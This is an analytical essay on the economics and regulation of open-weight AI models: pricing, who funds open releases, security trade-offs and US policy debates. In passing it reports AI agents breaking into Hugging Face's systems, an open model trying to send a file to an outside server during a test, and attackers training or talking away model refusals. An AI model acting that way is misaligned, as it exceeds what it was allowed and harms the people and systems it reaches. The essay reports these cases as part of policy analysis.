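Lower prices can reduce a developer's profit more than lost customers do. Suppose inference costs half of what a customer pays. If that cost stays the same, a 20% price cut, like the one on Claude Opus 5.5, removes 40% of the margin on each sale, and a 50% cut, like OpenAI's in September, removes all of it. Both developers presumably reduced their costs as well, since neither would gain much from selling at cost.

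At Anthropic's present level of spending, even a modest price cut would greatly increase its operating loss. If it had charged 10% less for the same number of tokens between July and September, its revenue would have been $1.7 billion lower and its operating loss about four times as large. A cheap open model could force a cut of that size without winning many customers, as Patience argues, but so could another discount from OpenAI.

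## Who pays for open-weight models

Somebody also had to pay to train the open-weight models that put pressure on Anthropic's prices. At Amazon's 2025 cloud conference, Matt Garman, who runs the company's cloud business, told analysts that open-weight models were expensive to develop and often had no obvious way to pay for themselves. RedMonk summarizes his view as "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." On 1 December 2026, Amazon published the weights of Ergo.

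Companies that publish model weights usually expect to earn back what they spend on the models from another source. The supply of open models therefore depends on how long that income lasts and whether publishing weights still helps bring it in.

### Selling what a model needs

A company that sells chips or cloud computing can gain from free models much as a company that sells ink gains from cheap printers.

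The hypothetical cloud company in this table spends $1 billion training a model and keeps 30% of what customers pay it to run the model. Publishing the weights triples the use of the model but also lets rivals host it. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Decision | Total spending on running the model | Share the company hosts | Its margin | Profit after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights secret | 4 | All | 1.2 | 0.2 |
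| Publish them | 12 | Half | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Publish them | 12 | A quarter | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Publishing beats secrecy here only if the company keeps more than a third of the hosting business.

Amazon has good reason to expect a large share. It already sold access to more than 100 open-weight models when it launched its own, Ergo, according to *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026). Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second on Amazon's Trainium3 chips, and 2,200 on a new system that adds a second processor. Amazon optimised the model for its own hardware, so it is unclear how easy it will be to run elsewhere at first, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Anyone can download Ergo, but Amazon can offer it at high speed for $3 per million output tokens, a fifth of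 K3's list price.

Amazon also saw a gap in the market. Peter DeSantis, the executive in charge of its models and chips, said customers wanted "a competitive open model from a partner they trust". Millward reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (2026) that these customers were worried about security, regulation and continuity of supply. Demand for open models was also growing quickly. Their share of tokens on a service run by the data company Databricks rose from 7% in July to 31% in November.

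To fill that gap, Amazon needed only the best American open model, even if foreign ones were better. Amazon (2026) kept some programming tasks from its own businesses out of the training data and tested Ergo on them. Ergo completed 65% of them, compared with 59% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 85% for the closed Claude Opus 5.5. But K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks in the same comparison.

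Gillin and Millward both describe Ergo's licence as free of charge, so the revenue share that Lambert noticed presumably applies only to some companies that sell access to the model. If so, Amazon would earn a little even when a rival hosts Ergo.

Nvidia has less reason to care who hosts a model, since it sells chips to most of the hosts. Its profits on chips can easily pay for its Nemotron models. Similarly, IBM gives away its small Granite models because it sells consulting and software to the businesses that use them.

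But a company can profit from open models without paying for one near the frontier. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra completed only 4% of Amazon's programming tasks and none of the tasks in a public command-line test. Amazon is a competitor and ran both tests, but the differences are too large for a slightly unfair setup to explain. Nvidia also benefits when closed developers buy its chips, so it doesn't need open models to catch up with closed ones.

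### Finding customers

Moonshot mainly sells access to its own models and has no chip or cloud business to pay for training. Publishing the weights brings it customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company but will use a Chinese model on an American cloud. It also brings attention that a start-up could hardly afford to buy.

Publishing a model's weights does not remove all distrust. In October the Canadian company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Cohere was running the model in an isolated environment, a precaution customers can take only if they have the weights.

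Moonshot also keeps each model's weights to itself for a short time. It published K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, and K3.1 Pro's after 12 days. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically wait 10 to 14 days, while American developers often wait 100 days or more if they publish at all. RedMonk thinks such delays are now more often for commercial reasons than for safety.

Twelve days is too short to recover much of the cost of training. The invented developer from the earlier sections, with its margin of $2 billion a month, would earn only $0.8 billion in that time towards a $6 billion training bill. Moonshot's costs are surely lower, but it still has to earn most of its money after publication, from its own service and licence fees, or raise it from investors.

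Other open-weight start-ups adapt models for particular customers, host them or build agents for businesses. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) notes that investors have put far less into these companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic. The market is also crowded, and Lambert wrote in February that only the most successful open models win many users. He expected many smaller developers to move into a niche or find another business plan.

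On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla calls the first increase in list prices for an open model. Any host can run DeepSeek's published weights and charge less, so the increase will last only if hosts are short of chips or customers don't bother to switch.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in more than five years. Developers who wanted open weights had been using Llama, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen. EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models* presents the release as a response to these rivals and cites Sam Altman's earlier statement that the company was "on the wrong side of history" about open source.

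The release put little of OpenAI's income at risk. The smaller gpt-oss model could run on a home computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. On one test, the two models made up answers to 49% and 53% of questions, compared with 16% for OpenAI's older closed model o1. Publishing the weights also gave OpenAI a new outlet in Amazon, which had never sold an OpenAI product before. GeekWire reports that Microsoft had exclusive cloud rights to OpenAI's paid programming interface, but Amazon could offer the published weights and did so at once.

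### Meta and Alibaba change course

Meta has given the most idealistic reasons for publishing weights, and a practical one. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in a 2024 essay quoted in TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'* that Meta must always have the best technology and not depend on a competitor that could restrict what Meta builds. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could afford to give Llama away if this kept such a competitor from controlling the market.

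On 8 April 2026, Meta nevertheless released Muse Spark as a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls it a clean break from Llama, which had received a middling reaction. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include open models.

The first of these, Muse Glimmer, came out four months later, on 10 August. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a permissively licensed model with 30 billion weights, small enough to run locally. Zuckerberg published an essay the same day arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) suggests that Meta was also trying to regain momentum after its models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Meta also presented itself as the American answer to Chinese open models,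 which gave it a case for government support.

Meta promised to open a version of its much larger Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks, and did so 66 days later. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the open version's size as 816 billion weights and says that many developers can use it for free, which implies that some must pay. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta had released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, three days earlier. Muse Wonder must have been closed, since Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model.

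Meta has therefore resumed releasing open weights, but under a different policy. It now publishes good models and keeps its best one, Muse Wonder, closed, as Google does with Gemma and Gemini. If Zuckerberg's main motive were to stop a few companies from controlling the most powerful AI, Muse Wonder would be the most useful model to publish.

Alibaba has also switched between open and closed releases. In the summer of 2026 it opened Qwen3.8-Max, which it had at first kept closed. It released a version with 27 billion weights under a permissive licence, and the full version, with 2.4 trillion weights, under a licence that restricts commercial use. On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max, also with 2.4 trillion weights, and kept it closed. TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reports that small and medium-sized Qwen4 models will be open.

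Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max even though, on some work, it was worse than a model anyone could download. Alibaba's own charts put it slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on one programming test, but on another it scored 48.5, compared with 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for the open Kimi K3.1. This fits badly with the simple theory that companies publish their best model when they are behind and close it when they catch up.

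Amazon opened Ergo 15 days after Alibaba closed its best model. Both companies run large clouds, so an interest in selling computing power cannot by itself explain why they chose differently. The share of hosting each could expect to keep may explain it better. Much of the foreign demand for a published Qwen4-Max would probably go to American clouds, and Alibaba would earn little from it. Customers who download Ergo are much more likely to run it on Amazon's machines. Alibaba has not given this reason, but if it is correct, Alibaba's decision fits the third row of the table above and Amazon's fits the second.

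Alibaba charges $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max, less than a third of what Moonshot charged for the open K3, so Alibaba was not aiming for high prices, at least at launch.

The reasons for publishing are real, but each could disappear.

| Company | What publishing brings | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | More demand for chips | New leadership, or enough demand from closed developers |
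| Amazon | Customers for its cloud and its own chips | Rival hosts taking most of the business |
| Alibaba | Foreign users and developers | Foreign clouds taking most of the income |
| Meta | Independence from rivals, developers' goodwill and political support | A model good enough to sell |
| Moonshot | Foreign customers and attention | Investors who want a larger return |
| OpenAI | A presence among users of open models | A threat to its paid products |

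The newsletter article *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* argues that the supply of open models is secure because many developers publish them. When Meta closed Muse Spark in April, five other major developers were still publishing open models, and the supply was barely affected. If each of six developers had a 30% chance of stopping within a year, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all six would stop would be less than 0.1%.

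But their decisions are not independent, because rising training costs affect all of them and a change of policy in Beijing could affect several at once. Few of the six are also near the frontier. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro closed, the best open-weight model on 3 December could have been up to six months behind instead of three. The argument is therefore much stronger for open models in general than for the best ones.

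### What public money has built

Governments and non-profits also pay for open models, and they have less reason to withdraw them when a business plan changes. Their main programmes differ greatly in size.

| Programme | Money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Switzerland | Public supercomputer time and university staff | Models of 8 and 70 billion weights, with data and code |
| National AI Research Resource pilot, United States | Largely donated computing power | Access to computers and models for researchers |
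| Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), United States | $152 million over five years, about half of it public | Fully open models for science |
| OpenEuroLLM, European Union | €37.4 million | Open models for European languages |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund, China | $8 billion | Support for companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai |

Apertus is the national model that Mozilla praises. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025.

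A public project once came much closer to private ones in scale. Tan and colleagues note that France's national research centre supported BLOOM, which its developers trained on a French public supercomputer. BLOOM had 176 billion weights when it came out in 2022, about as many as GPT-3. By contrast, K3 has 40 times as many weights as the larger Apertus model. Size is a crude guide to ability, though. Ergo uses only 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion weights for each token, fewer than the larger Apertus model uses. But storing and training all of Ergo's weights takes far more machines than most public projects have.

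Ai2's budget for building open models is the largest in the table outside China, at $152 million. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation promised $75 million of this and the chipmaker Nvidia promised the other $77 million. The total comes to about $30 million a year, or 2% of the $1.5 billion that Matsuoka estimates for a single frontier training run in 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to match a given model halves every eight months. At that rate, a $1.5 billion model would take almost four years to come within reach of a $30 million budget. Followers often catch up faster because they can copy methods that work, but the wait could also be longer because they have to spend part of the budget on staff and experiments. Either way, the lag would be much longer than Moonshot's two or three months.

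Direct comparisons of ability are harder to find, partly because companies no longer treat these models as competitors. Amazon compared Ergo with seven other open-weight models, but not with Apertus or Olmo. It did include Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. That model completed 39% of Amazon's programming tasks, well behind Ergo and K3.1 Pro but far ahead of Nemotron 3 Ultra.

The US National AI Research Resource is meant to give researchers computing power, not to build a leading model. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, or about $430 million a year. The pilot that began in 2024 has been much smaller.

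China's much larger fund, at $8 billion, would pay for about five frontier training runs at 2026 prices, and RedMonk believes state money has greatly advanced the country's models. But the fund has to support a whole industry, and it equals only about 6% of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. If Matsuoka's lower projection is right, by 2030 it would cover less than half of one run. Chinese companies may receive other help that outsiders cannot see, so the state probably contributes more than the fund alone.

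None of these public programmes is replacing the companies. In China, public money is supplementing private money, but companies still decide what to build and, as Alibaba's choice in November suggests, whether to publish it. Elsewhere, publicly funded releases are much smaller in scale than private ones. Apertus and Olmo are more open than anything Amazon or Moonshot has published, which matters to scientists, but a business looking for the most capable free model would choose one from a private company.

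### If companies stopped publishing

The models already on people's machines would keep working. Someone who uses K3.1 Pro to sort customer emails would notice nothing at first. Tan and colleagues warn that some licences may not last as long as the files, since Meta can revoke its Llama licence. Businesses might then have to stop using a model they still have.

After a year without a better open release, K3.1 Pro would be about 15 months behind instead of three. People could still adapt it to new tasks, but they could not easily give it abilities that require a much larger training run.

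Public bodies could slow this decline if they were willing to release models that lag behind the frontier. On Epoch's trend, matching a model that cost $1.5 billion to train would cost about $375 million after 16 months and $190 million after two years. The American task force's $430 million a year would have paid for one such model annually at a 16-month lag, if the government had spent nearly all of it on training. Ai2 would need about six times its budget to train one a year at a two-year lag. These sums would rise each year with the cost of frontier training, but a large country or a group of smaller ones could afford them.

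Companies are less likely to stop releasing open models completely than to do what Meta and Alibaba have done, which is to publish smaller or older models and keep their best ones closed. Open models would then remain plentiful and handle most routine work, but the best of them would fall further behind the best closed models.

That would make closed models easier to finance. The developer in the earlier example needed a three-month lead to recover its costs, even if it earned nothing afterwards, and a 16-month lag would give it more than five times as long. If private developers stopped releasing open models, the need for public funding of open models would therefore grow, but much of the pressure that, in Ball's argument, leads the state to take over frontier training would disappear.

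## Whether governments will allow strong open-weight models

Governments could also make open models scarce by restricting them. China has the most control over supply because its companies publish the strongest open-weight models, which Xi Jinping has so far encouraged. The United States has more control over demand because many businesses that use these models are American. For more than a year, US officials have argued about whether to restrict the models, mainly on security grounds.

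### The security case for limits

A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model, but nobody can do these things once the weights are published. The companies that signed the July letter against restrictions, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concede that developers lose control of weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

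Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Some attackers may be able to get around the refusals without retraining the model. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant describes people on Russian-language hacking forums discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's restrictions. This is evidence that criminals were interested in the model, but not of how many attacks it led to.

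Dario Amodei worries that the balance between attack and defence could favour attackers much more in biology. In Anthropic's statement on open weights, he writes that a sufficiently capable model might help someone create a biological weapon quickly, while a defence would take years. If so, publishing such a model would help attackers far more than defenders, even though both could download it.

Amodei still opposes a ban on American businesses using Chinese models. He argues that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban would protect companies like his from competition without preventing attacks. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and accepts that they would work only if China took part. Otherwise, a Chinese developer could publish a model that had failed the American tests, and anyone could download it.

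### What happened at Hugging Face

The companies behind the July letter argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Hugging Face needed such a model that month, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems and left a log of more than 17,000 actions.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the closed models that the company tried first refused to analyse a log containing real attack commands. Its team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. This also kept the passwords and keys mentioned in the log inside the company.

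The incident is weaker evidence for open release than it first appears. Hugging Face itself says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. Commey (2026) adds in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that OpenAI traced the break-in mainly to an internal research model with reduced safeguards. The attack happened even though that model's weights were secret, but publishing them would not have prevented it.

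Commey suggests two ways to help defenders without publishing a model. A provider could offer an emergency mode to investigators whose identity it has verified, but it would have to recognise them during an attack that may have compromised their accounts. Alternatively, an organisation could keep a vetted model on its own machines, but someone would have to choose that organisation before an attack. Published weights avoid both problems, which matters most to small organisations that no provider is likely to choose.

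Stout argues more broadly that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, so local open models may be the only affordable way to do jobs such as detecting fraudulent emails. But a modest model may be good enough for much of this work, so his argument supports open models in general more than it supports open models near the frontier.

### Whom does withholding delay?

When a developer withholds a model, a government or a well-organised criminal group may still get its abilities by stealing the weights, distilling the model or finding a foreign equivalent. Many defenders have fewer options, so a restriction could delay them more than the attackers it is aimed at.

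Commey's model gives each group a constant yearly rate, λ, at which it obtains an adequate substitute. The probability that a group has one after t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

If the developer publishes the weights, every group that can run them gets the capability immediately. Release therefore raises a group's chance of having the capability after t years by e^(−λt). The table shows the results after one year. Casual attackers are people who would use a public model but would not bother to find a substitute.

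| Group | Yearly rate (λ) | Chance of having the capability if the developer withholds it | Increase from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 50 points |
| Casual attackers | Close to 0 | Close to 0% | Nearly 100 points |

Release helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers here, because more of those attackers than defenders would have obtained the capability anyway. But it helps casual attackers most. Commey counts their misuse separately, as a continuing harm that increases when a model is public. Open release also carries a one-time penalty for irreversible harm, since nobody can recall a model that proves more dangerous than expected. Either could outweigh the advantage to defenders.

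An attacker may also be able to cause more damage with the model than a defender can prevent with it. In that case, 39 extra points for attackers could matter more than 50 for defenders.

The rates are assumed for illustration. If attackers found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release would add 82 points for attackers and 22 for defenders.

Commey then adds the other costs and benefits and compares four policies. With the illustrative values, the best policy is to give selected defenders early access and publish the weights later with safeguards. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, followed by permanent control and then release with few safeguards. Safeguards are useful because they deter some casual attackers, even though skilled attackers can remove them.

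The ranking depends heavily on the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of values, immediate release with safeguards was best in 44%, early access for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18% and release with few safeguards in 7%. When Commey allowed a wider range of values, permanent control was best in 32% and release with safeguards in 33%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is right. The model is more useful for identifying what governments would need to measure, such as how quickly each group can find a substitute.

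### The lag as a buffer

Lambert thinks the months-long lag between a closed model and its open equivalent, which he calls a "natural buffer", already gives society some protection. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, their developers can control access to it, and everyone else can prepare for open models to have it too.

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to use this time by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that secure important software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says this gave the organisations time to find and fix weaknesses before similar models became widely available.

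Finding the weaknesses was easier than fixing them. Aspen Digital reports that by 22 May Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which they had fixed 75. Several maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. The programme was only weeks old, so many fixes may have followed, but a short lag is of limited use if maintainers are already overwhelmed.

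By August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 on one test of finding known security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime.

Commey has a formula for the value of such a head start. If defenders put protection in place at a yearly rate μ, and τ is the length of the head start in years, the probability that they finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release is

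μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the attackers' rate. The table uses Commey's illustrative values of 0.95 for λ and 2.5 for μ, so defenders take about five months on average.

| Head start | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% |
| Three months | 42% |
| Six months | 60% |
| Unlimited | 72% |

On these figures, Z.ai's two weeks would achieve little, while a six-month lag would be considerably safer than a three-month one. Even an unlimited head start is not completely safe, because attackers may find a substitute first.

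Defenders also need time to distribute fixes. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could use published security fixes to work out attacks on users who had not yet updated. Software companies can reduce this danger by delivering updates faster, which would also protect users against attackers using closed models.

Lambert believes the danger from current models is small. He wrote in July that releasing Mythos as an open-weight model would have caused little harm, though he admitted that public evidence was limited. He expects later models to be more dangerous, and thinks a model alone at the frontier should not be open. He also warns that strict regulation would only slightly delay open models while leading people to think they no longer needed to prepare.

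His argument works best for problems that people can fix in a few months, such as software flaws. The biological defences Amodei describes would take years, longer than any measured lag. For such a danger, a government that relied on the buffer would have to keep open models from ever acquiring the ability, or start building the defence years before any model had it.

### Bostrom on openness and caution

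A more serious concern than misuse is that developers might lose control of a very advanced AI. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some kinds of openness could make this more likely by narrowing the leading developer's advantage.

Suppose a developer has nearly finished a powerful system and wants to spend time making it safe. If it is six months ahead of its rivals, it can delay for up to six months and still finish first. If rivals can use its published code and research to cut that lead to two months, it can spend only two months on safety, and with no lead, any delay would mean losing.

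Bostrom thought that the short-term effects of openness would be mostly good and that developers should probably be open about their safety methods and goals. He was more worried about openness about source code, scientific methods and possibly capabilities. Published weights were not his main subject, but they raise the same concern when they help followers catch up.

One reply is that the leader's closest rival is usually another closed developer. If OpenAI is a month behind Anthropic, an open model three months behind does not reduce the time Anthropic can spend on safety. Open models become the main constraint only if the closed developers agree to slow down together, as Amodei wants.

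Another reply is that a developer with a long lead may not use it to be more cautious. It could spend the extra months making its model more powerful, or use its position to gain control over everyone else. Bostrom recognised that openness could make such a monopoly less likely. Lambert thinks any single company would probably have trouble controlling such important technology safely, and prefers to have more people involved.

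Lambert also expects open models to slow the whole race by reducing closed developers' income. The leader might then have a smaller lead but more time before anyone built a dangerous system. This would make caution easier if such systems are still far off, because governments and researchers would have longer to prepare. But a developer already close to building one could still pause only until its rivals caught up.

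### What Washington considered

The dispute over Kimi K3 revived plans that American officials had already considered. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The White House considered making companies that hosted Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches. Officials who wanted less regulation stopped both plans.

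On 22 July, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation and of using restricted Nvidia computers in Thailand. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were possible if distillation amounted to theft. Stout points out that the alleged offences were improper access to a closed model and evasion of chip controls. Both would have been just as serious if Moonshot had not released K3's weights.

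Two days later, the signatories of the industry letter asked the government to use targeted laws against unlawful copying and to leave ordinary distillation and open models alone. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting, officials had considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. After the industry objected, they backed off and turned to making American models more competitive.

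According to the same reporting, OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. In public, OpenAI signed the letter and Amodei said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. The accounts may be compatible, because a company can seek measures against particular Chinese developers without opposing open models in general. Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, for example, all profit when customers use open models.

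In August, the White House showed leading AI companies a voluntary framework for testing models before release. According to Xinhua, which cited the American press, it covered closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and left out American open-weight models, at least at first. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the framework explicitly did not restrict open models after release. The framework therefore initially left out the models that developers, unlike with closed ones, cannot withdraw if something goes wrong.

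Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the US government had still not blacklisted any developer for distillation by mid-October. By November, officials were discussing a milder measure that would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they used Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, Reuters, 2026). It was unclear how much support the plan had.

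### The House chairs' report

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairs compared these models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked well. The government later paid billions of dollars to help remove it.

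The report describes how American companies use the models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) says that versions of Alibaba's Qwen handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with Airbnb's guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000. Replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take six months.

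Six months is a serious inconvenience, but much shorter than the years the chairs warn it would take to remove the models from the whole economy. Weights also differ from network equipment. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, which the committees accept greatly reduces the risk of data going directly to China. A hidden fault could still affect the models' answers, and the report warns that ordinary tests may miss it.

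*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs warned companies against using Chinese open-weight models and recommended keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also wanted the country to build its own open models, because they found that no American developer offered the same combination of price, performance and flexibility. Amazon released Ergo 11 days later. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

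### Banning a file

A broad ban would be difficult to enforce. American trade laws mainly regulate transactions, and downloading a free model may not count as one. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese model developers and had not paid them.

| Measure | What it could reach | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trade blacklist | American exports to the developer | Americans who download the model |
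| Emergency sanctions | Payments to and contracts with the developer | The published file itself |
| Rules for cloud companies | Large services that sell access | Companies that run the model themselves |
| Procurement ban | Federal agencies and contractors | Everyone else |
| Compulsory disclosure | Companies worried about their reputation | Companies that are not |

Stout explains that the Entity List restricts what Americans may export to a company, not what they may download from it. Freely published software generally falls outside export rules. A source told Axios that blacklisting Chinese developers would effectively cut off American access to their models. Stout describes the law more precisely, but the source could be right about the practical effect, because many businesses would avoid a blacklisted developer's model even if using it were legal.

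The government could try to ban model weights under its emergency economic powers. But the law that grants these powers exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. A court might decide that weights are different because people use them to run a service rather than read them. Stout thinks restrictions on services and transactions are more likely to survive in court.

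K3's licence makes the model easier to restrict than most, because large hosts need an agreement with Moonshot. Sanctions could make that agreement illegal, and the hosts would then have to break the licence or drop the model. Requiring such agreements helps a developer recover its training costs, but it also gives a government much more to ban than a fully permissive licence would.

### Removing the dangerous material

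Developers can also try to make open weights less dangerous before publishing them. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reversed about a sixth of the improvement.

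This protection should be harder to undo than a trained refusal, because a user would have to teach the model what it never learned. But the small effect suggests that much of a model's hacking ability may come from general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. Filtering may also make the model less useful to defenders in Hugging Face's position.

Governments could encourage such efforts by making access to their markets depend on safety. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes admitting any model that passes tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Moonshot would then have a commercial reason to remove dangerous abilities, which it would lack if the United States simply banned its models. People could still download a rejected model from elsewhere, and a developer could publish a model that passed the tests but that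 users later made dangerous.

### Would limits protect private AI or draw in the state?

If the United States kept businesses from using Chinese models, American closed developers would have more time to earn back their costs. At the beginning of December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed frontier, and the best American one was about six months behind. The hypothetical developer from the earlier sections would only just recover its $6 billion training cost with a three-month lead, but it would bring in $12 billion with a six-month lead.

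The real gain would be smaller, because customers outside the United States could still use Chinese models. American open developers such as Amazon would also benefit from the ban and might catch up faster. Still, restricting Chinese models would make private frontier training easier to finance and Ball's route to state provision less likely.

The same restriction could lead to more public spending on open models. The House chairs want an American alternative, and the companies behind the July letter asked for investment in shared training data and more computing power for start-ups and researchers. If the government discouraged businesses from using the cheapest good models, it would face pressure to help replace them. Open models would probably then receive some public support, alongside a more profitable market for closed ones.

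Governments are also starting to control closed models. In April, Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic was effectively deciding who could use one of the most advanced hacking systems ever built. By July, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the administration was deciding which organisations could use new frontier models. A White House official disputed this, saying the government did not approve private companies' releases. But the administration had asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6, even if it had no formal power to approve the release.

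Such control could cost a developer much of its income. In the earlier example, a four-month lead earned $8 billion against a training cost of $6 billion. If the government kept the model off general sale for the first two months, and open developers still caught up on the same date, the model would earn only $4 billion. The loss might be smaller in practice, because rivals could not distil the model until they had access to it, and so might catch up later. If the government permanently limited sales to a few approved customers, though, it might have to pay for the training itself, perhaps through the cost-plus contracts that Arrow described. The state would then be funding frontier AI because the models were dangerous, even without competition from open models.

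An episode in December 2026 gave a first indication of how this might work. OpenAI and Anthropic had used AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic methods, which protect things such as bank payments and private messages, and had told the government. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

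The companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The government had therefore sought to influence private research without taking it over, and the companies kept control of their models. Their restrictions covered the findings, not open weights. But the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research.

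Open models could severely test Goldwasser's point. If an open model could find the same weaknesses a few months later, its users would not need the companies' secret results. Organisations have often taken years to replace a cryptographic method, much longer than open models now lag behind closed ones. The American government would then have a far stronger reason to stop that model's release than it had with K3, but no direct way to do so if the developer were in China.
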